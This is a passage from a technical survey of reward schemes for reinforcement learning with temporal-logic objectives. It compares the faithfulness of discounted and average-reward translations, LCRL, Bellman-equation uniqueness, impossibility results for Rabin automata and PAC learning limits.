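They prove that the value of each policy approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, provided that γ_B also approaches 1, but slowly enough that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0. This condition keeps the discount for waiting small compared with the discount for a reward. Their experiments set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999, which gives the gamble a value of 0.9 and the safe policy a value of about 0.999. If the safe policy had to take 1,000 non-accepting steps between acceptances, its value would fall to about 0.50 and the learner would again choose the gamble. As with the earlier schemes, a safe choice of parameters depends on the unknown MDP.

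In January 2020, Hahn and colleagues proposed a version with one parameter, which they summarized as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". The agent earns 1 for each accepting transition, and only these transitions discount later rewards, by the factor ζ from the target-state construction. A reward that comes after i earlier ones therefore counts ζ^i. In the target-state construction, ζ^i is the probability that a run has taken i accepting transitions without moving to the target. The two schemes therefore give every positional policy the same expected total, so the old proof also applies to the new scheme.

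Q-learning normally applies its own discount, γ, at every step. Hahn and colleagues show that the combination is equivalent to the Duke scheme with γ_B = ζγ. They prefer their formulation because it separates the parameter that makes the rewards faithful (ζ) from the one that makes the learning converge (γ).

Hasanbeig and colleagues later answered the criticism of LCRL with almost the same rule. In the 2023 text, they suggest a discount factor η that is below 1 when the reward is positive and 1 otherwise. They call this "a possible tuning strategy" and do not pursue it because they do not consider it central to their setup. But Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2022) had already described it in *LCRL* as what their software does, with a default η of 0.95. For a single accepting set, η has exactly the same role as ζ.

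The rule handles the gamble, but η must still be close enough to 1. Suppose one policy collects seven rewards and then always fails, while another collects none until it either succeeds forever or fails, each with probability 0.5. At η = 0.9, the first is worth about 5.2 and the second 5, so the learner chooses the policy that always fails. At 0.99, the values are about 6.8 and 50. The 2023 proof rules out rewards before a run settles, on the ground that a run cannot leave the automaton's final part. But a run can stay in that part and visit accepting states for a while before it stops visiting them, as in the *deferred* model.

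The LCRL papers also give a formula for the resulting total reward that does not quite match the rule, because the exponent of η counts only earlier rewards at the current state instead of all earlier rewards. Under this formula, a loop with two rewarding states would be worth twice as much as a loop with one, so a policy with a 0.6 chance of reaching the loop with two would beat a policy certain to reach the loop with one. The software's Q-learning update avoids this by applying η to everything that follows a reward.

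Hasanbeig and colleagues tested how sensitive their tool is to η and the learning rate on a frozen-lake task, in which an agent crosses slippery ice. Across 25 combinations of the two settings, each between 0.2 and 0.99, the learned policies succeeded in 95.7% of trials on average, compared with a maximum possible 99.8%. But in this reachability task, rewards start only after the agent has succeeded. In theory, every η therefore ranks the policies correctly, so the test provides little evidence about tasks where the agent can collect rewards and still fail.

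They also criticise the Duke scheme because its rewards can be sparse and small. Each reward is indeed only 0.01 when γ_B is 0.99, but multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. This objection therefore concerns the speed of learning, not its correctness.

### A discount factor of 1 brings another problem

A discount factor of 1 between rewards removes the penalty for waiting, but the Bellman equation, which Q-learning relies on, can then have many solutions. The equation sets the value of a state equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with a three-state example.

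From the first state, action α leads to an accepting state and action β leads to a non-accepting one. The agent can't leave either one. With the Duke rewards and γ = 1, the accepting state's value V must satisfy V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B·V, so V is 1. For the non-accepting state, the equation is V = V, which any number solves, including 2, and that value would make β look better than α. Xuan and her co-authors prove that, for a fixed policy, the true value is the only solution if γ is below 1. It is also the only solution if γ is 1 and every state in a class that the agent never leaves and that contains no accepting state has value 0.

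Xuan and colleagues list the 2023 version of LCRL among the methods that allow this setting, and separately call the constant discount in the 2019 version technically flawed. Changing the discount to answer one criticism therefore exposes LCRL to the other.

| Version of LCRL | Discount | Prefers the gamble | Unique Bellman solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 preprint | constant, below 1 | yes, above about 0.11 | yes |
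| 2019 paper with the rebuttal | constant, 1 allowed | yes, above about 0.11 | only below 1 |
| 2022 software | η after a reward, otherwise 1 | no | not in general |
| 2023 text | constant, or the η rule as an option | depends on the option | depends on the option |

Hahn and colleagues had found the same problem in their own schemes in 2020. In their example, the agent can wait in a state or take an accepting action that may lead to a dead end. Waiting leads back to the same state, so Q-learning sets its value to that of the best action there. A lucky streak can push the estimate for waiting towards 1, although the true value is below 3/4, and the estimate can never come down again. This can happen even if all estimates start at 0, which would have prevented the error in the three-state example.

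They fix this by having Q-learning discount every step, with a factor so close to 1 that the best policy stays the same. Such a factor always exists, but the general bound they cite is of little practical help. With four states and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, it guarantees the right policy only when the factor is within about 10⁻³⁸ of 1. They used 0.99999.

Non-uniqueness also affects the certificate that LCRL provides with its policies. The 2018 algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from counts and uses them to compute the highest achievable satisfaction probability. The computation starts with a value of 1 everywhere except in the automaton's traps, and Hasanbeig and colleagues rely on the equation for these values having only one solution. In their grid tests, the results matched those of the model checker PRISM. But in the variant of the gamble with the goal GF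 g and an unlabelled dead end, the automaton has no trap, so the dead end's value starts at 1 and stays there, although no run from it can satisfy the goal.

### Four schemes on eleven models

In 2020, Hahn and colleagues compared four reward schemes on 11 small models to find out how much faithfulness matters in practice. Three were faithful: the target state with a reward only at the end, the target state with a reward for every accepting transition, and the ζ-biased discount. The fourth gave a reward of 1 for every accepting transition under a constant discount. They did not test LCRL itself, but the fourth scheme matches LCRL's original reward when there is a single accepting set.

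They ran Q-learning 207,900 times, three times for each combination of settings, which took more than 100 days of processor time. They first kept the settings whose estimated value came within 5% of the highest estimate, a check that requires no knowledge of the MDP. They then used a model checker to test whether the learned policies came within 1% of the best satisfaction probability. For seven of the models, the table gives the fastest time in seconds among settings that passed both checks.

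| Model | Target state, final reward | Target state, every acceptance | ζ-biased discount | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy or gamble | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| *Deferred* chains | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.43 |
| 5 × 5 grid from 2014 | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| Traffic network | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.11 |
| Large frozen lake | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| Grid with random wind | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
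| Grid with three coupons | 1.17 | 12.77 | 1.70 | 44.58 |

The final-reward target state and the ζ-biased discount were about equally fast except on the windy grid, where the discount was 12 times faster. The discount was also more reliable, as its fastest setting that passed the first check failed the second in only two models, compared with six for the final-reward scheme. Rewarding every acceptance on the way to the target state led to seven such failures. Q-learning overestimated its values by a factor of up to about 3.5, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to the high variance of the rewards and to Q-learning's tendency to overestimate.

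The simple reward was the slowest scheme in 10 of the 11 models, yet its fastest setting passed the second check in all of them. With this reward, the learner even found the safe policy in the model designed to make it fail, where the gamble succeeds with probability 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.99999, the gamble is worth about 90,000 and the safe policy about 50,000, so a learner that had maximised its reward would have gambled. Hahn and colleagues conclude that Q-learning found the safe policy because it had not yet converged.

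## What no reward scheme can do: results from 2021 to 2026

By 2020, the repaired schemes had correctness proofs, but each proof required a parameter such as ζ to exceed a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can avoid this condition. Their standard is an optimality-preserving translation, which receives only the states, actions, labels and formula. Every policy that maximises the resulting reward must also maximise the satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are.

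"Faithful" can therefore mean that every MDP has some parameter value that works or, more strongly, that one choice works for all transition probabilities. Trivedi's group and the Duke group proved faithfulness in the weaker sense. In practice, as Alur and colleagues note, people set ζ to a large default value.

Discounted rewards can't be faithful in the stronger sense, even for the simple goal of reaching a state once. The proof uses the four-state MDP in which the agent either gambles or waits. Suppose the designer has fixed the rewards and the discount factor. If the gamble always reaches the goal and the waiting state has no exit, gambling must earn a higher discounted return than waiting by some margin. Suppose the gamble is then changed to fail very rarely, and the agent can leave the waiting state with a tiny probability at each step. Waiting is now the better policy, since it reaches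 the goal with probability 1. But the agent usually leaves so late that discounting makes the rewards after that negligible, so gambling still earns the higher return. The argument also covers rewards that depend on the agent's entire history.

Average reward can handle this goal: the agent earns 1 at every step after reaching the state. GF g is harder.

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs rewards. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only the labels is optimality-preserving for GF g (visit g infinitely often) under average reward. A policy can visit g infinitely often but so rarely that its average reward is close to that of a policy that never visits g. A policy that visits g at every step but fails with a small probability then earns more. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads the MDP's states could succeed.

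### Why Rabin automata resist translation

For Rabin automata, no reward scheme can work even in the weaker sense. In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) use a general theorem to explain why attempts like the one in 2014 had to fail. The same six people wrote the 2018 paper.

The theorem concerns memoryless reward translations, whose rewards depend only on the automaton's current transition and a few parameters. The parameters may depend on the MDP, but the rewards must rank policies by satisfaction probability, up to an arbitrarily small error. The theorem also assumes that the objective is convex, meaning that if several positional policies are optimal, so is a policy that chooses randomly among their actions at each step. Discounted reward has this property.

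If acceptance depends on transitions, a Rabin automaton for the goal (FG a) ∨ (FG b) needs only one state, with one loop for a and one for b. In an MDP where the agent moves freely between two cells, labelled a and b, the reward can then depend only on the current label.

Always choosing a and always choosing b both succeed. Tossing a coin at each step fails with probability 1, because both labels keep coming up. Since the two constant policies are equally good, they must earn the same reward, V. But the coin-tossing policy then also earns V, whatever the penalties and discount factors.

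A designer might try to escape by making a slightly more valuable than b. Always choosing a would then be the only one of the three policies to maximise reward. This would violate the theorem's ranking requirement, but not the 2020 definition of faithfulness, which only requires that reward-maximising policies be right. The theorem does not cover this case, but another MDP rules it out for the one-state automaton. At the start, the agent has three options:

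- stay on a forever or on b forever, with probability 0.5 each
- stay on a forever with probability 0.9, otherwise alternate between a and b
- stay on b forever with probability 0.9, otherwise alternate

Only the first option is certain to succeed. Its value is halfway between the values of a forever and b forever, and the value of alternating is also somewhere between them. The second option beats the first if a forever is worth more, the third beats the first if b forever is worth more, and all three tie if the two are worth the same. A learner can therefore maximise its reward and still fail one time in ten, even if the designer knew every probability in advance.

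Hahn and colleagues' general criterion concerns the sets of automaton states that a run can visit infinitely often. They argue that if a memoryless translation to a convex objective exists, the union of accepting sets must be accepting, and the union of rejecting sets must be rejecting, whenever some run can visit every state in the union infinitely often. They apply this criterion to the standard acceptance conditions. A parity condition numbers each state and accepts a run if the highest number that recurs infinitely often is odd. A Streett condition accepts exactly the runs that the corresponding Rabin condition rejects.

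| Condition | Accepting sets closed under union | Rejecting sets closed under union | Memoryless translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | yes | yes | yes |
| Parity | yes | yes | yes |
| Rabin | not always | yes | not in general |
| Streett | yes | not always | not in general |

There is also an intuitive reason why no reward can capture the example goal. If a reward captured a Rabin condition, the negated reward would capture the opposite condition, which would then also have an optimal positional policy. But the opposite of the example goal is to see both a and b infinitely often, and a deterministic policy needs memory to alternate between them.

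A Rabin condition with a single pair passes the test. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues had already found rewards for this case in games against an adversary, where LDBAs do not work in general. The agent earns a small reward in G and nothing in B. The discount is heavier in G than in neutral states, and heaviest in B. As the discount factors approach 1 at suitably different speeds, each value approaches the satisfaction probability. For several pairs, they guarantee only a lower bound on that probability.

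Their idea also shows a mistake in the printed criterion, which is defined on states although rewards may depend on transitions. For example, a two-state automaton for the same goal can remember the last label. The criterion rules out a memoryless translation for this automaton, because each state alone is an accepting set but the two together are not. Yet the goal now amounts to changing state only finitely often, which is a single Rabin pair on transitions. If each repeated label earns 0.0001 with a discount of 0.9999, and each change earns nothing with a discount of 0.99, then staying on one label is worth 1 and choosing each label by a coin toss is worth about 0.01.

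The proof wrongly assumes that a mixture of nearly optimal policies is nearly optimal. When the agent starts on b, always choosing a is worth 0.99, but mixing that policy with always choosing b loses almost all the value. Average reward is not convex in the paper's sense, although the paper lists it as an example. If repeating the previous choice earns 1 and changing it earns 0, both constant policies average 1, while choosing by coin toss averages 0.5. The main conclusion still holds, since the one-state automaton has no faithful memoryless translation to either discounted or average reward.

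The theorem also does not rule out extra memory. A designer can convert a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton and translate that into rewards, although the conversion can multiply the number of states by a factorial.

### Average reward with more memory

Memory was also the answer to the question about average reward that Alur and colleagues had left open. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, first show that rewards based only on the MDP's own transitions are not enough. Their example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A finite detour doesn't change the average reward, so a car that never visits the station earns as much as one that visits it once. This result is more modest than the 2022 theorem because it covers only rewards that cannot use the automaton's state.

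Their main theorem shows that every omega-regular objective has a finite-memory reward machine whose average reward is faithful in the stronger sense. This does not contradict the earlier negative result for GF g, because the machine reads the MDP's states as well as the labels.

Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The designer can list sets of product states in which the agent can stay forever and satisfy the objective by following one prescribed action per state. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step inside a listed set, but if the agent deviates from the prescribed action there, it gets no reward from then on. A run's average reward is therefore either 1 or 0, regardless of how often it takes accepting transitions. In the earlier choice between a safe policy and a gamble, the safe policy now averages 1 and the gamble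 averages p.

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine keeps a list of those the agent has taken. Because this list may be incomplete, the machine may reward the agent for staying in a set that it can leave by chance. But if the agent keeps following the prescribed actions, the missing transition eventually occurs with probability 1, and the machine adds it to the list. If the agent deviates from those actions, rewards can resume only after it discovers a new transition.

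Le and colleagues prove that no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that the best average reward equals the best satisfaction probability. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best therefore has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best.

The general construction needs an exponentially large machine. The petrol station example has only two MDP states, two actions and three automaton states, but these allow 24 product transitions and hence more than 16 million possible records. A designer who knows which transitions are possible needs a machine only about as large as the automaton.

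A faithful average reward is useful only if an algorithm can maximise it. Earlier convergence proofs did not cover MDPs with several regions that the agent cannot leave. To cover them, Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems, using a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an accuracy of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k² in round k. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. There are only finitely many positional policies, so if each round returns one, every successful round from some point on returns an optimal policy. The proof requires finitely many states and actions and a fully observable state, and it gives no way to tell when the algorithm has reached that point.

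The same technique would work with the Duke group's discounting scheme. If its parameters rise towards 1 as the accuracy improves, they eventually pass the unknown threshold for any given MDP, so convergence in the limit does not require faithfulness in the stronger sense.

Kazemi and colleagues (journal version, March 2026) avoid both restarts and the exponential machine by covering fewer cases. They assume that every state is reachable from every other and that adding a finite prefix to a successful run never makes it fail. Under these assumptions, the best satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1.

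The product of the MDP and the automaton can still trap the agent. For the goal (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), an automaton may commit permanently to one half. The scheme therefore adds an action that resets the automaton, but not the MDP, and carries a penalty. Each accepting transition earns a reward of 1. The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever, and the required size depends on the MDP, so the scheme is faithful only in the weaker sense.

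In their main experiment, they tried 200 random combinations of settings per method and model, training for 10 million steps each time without restarts. On many models, neither the target-state method nor the Duke scheme succeeded with any combination, while the new method always succeeded with at least one. That supports the case for average reward in tasks without restarts, but the older methods were designed for training in episodes, with restarts. When the older methods could restart and all settings were tuned by hand, the new method was fastest on three of ten models and tied for fastest on one. On the largest grid, it took 16.4 seconds, compared with 3.5 and 3.1 for the others.

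### What a learner can guarantee from finite data

All these theorems concern a learner that eventually finds the best policy. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee is stronger. It requires that, with high probability, the learner outputs at most N policies that are not nearly optimal, where N may depend on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy but not on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for all safety goals, such as G¬b.

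Their proof compares two versions of an MDP with two rooms. The agent can stay in the first room or move permanently to the second. In one version, the first room is safe and the second has a probability δ of disaster at each step; in the other, the first room has that risk and the second is safe. Disaster is certain to happen eventually in the dangerous room, so no policy is nearly optimal in both versions.

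Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to output at most a million bad policies, and let δ be 5 × 10⁻⁸. With a probability of about 0.9, nothing goes wrong in the first 2,000,001 steps, and the algorithm receives the same data in both versions. Each policy it outputs is good for at most one version, so at least one version has more than a million bad policies.

At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin showed exactly which LTL formulas have PAC algorithms. As Alur and colleagues summarise the result, a formula has one only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. "Reach g within ten steps" meets this condition, but F g, G¬b and GF g do not.

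These limits apply to every scheme in the dispute, including the faithful ones. Discounted rewards have PAC algorithms, but the number of samples they need grows as the discount factor approaches 1, and how close to 1 it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. A faithful translation therefore gives the learner the right objective without bounding in advance how many samples it will need.

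Extra knowledge about the environment can make learning guarantees possible. If the learner knows that no positive probability is below 0.01, about 460 uneventful steps in a room are enough to rule out a hidden danger with 99% confidence. Other PAC algorithms require knowledge of which transitions are possible. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi published a PAC algorithm in 2024 that, according to Le and colleagues, instead requires the ε-recurrence time.

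Another approach is to bound regret, the total shortfall against the best policy during learning. Kazemi and colleagues cite a 2025 "regret-free" algorithm by Majumdar, Salamati and co-authors that identifies the MDP's structure from data with a certain confidence. By the two-room argument, reaching that confidence in a fixed number of steps requires some information about how small the probabilities can be.

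### How later papers use the criticisms

Alur and colleagues, who thank Trivedi for feedback on a draft, accept the criticism of LCRL. They cite the 2019 counterexample to show that a fixed reward for accepting states does not always preserve optimality when the discount factor is below 1.

Le and colleagues group the 2014 Rabin scheme with LCRL and the Duke scheme as translations that generally fail unless the designer chooses a suitable discount factor. This understates the Rabin scheme's problem, because no discount factor gives the right policy in the four-cell grid.

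By 2026, Trivedi's group had shifted its emphasis. Kazemi and colleagues list the 2014 scheme and LCRL among earlier approaches but don't repeat the counterexamples. They object instead that such methods rely on episodes and on discount factors close to 1, which is equally true of the group's earlier work. They also accept that Le and colleagues have addressed the open problem about average reward.

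In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) considers the provably correct methods impractical because it is unclear how to choose the parameters that guarantee optimality, and because the methods need too many samples.
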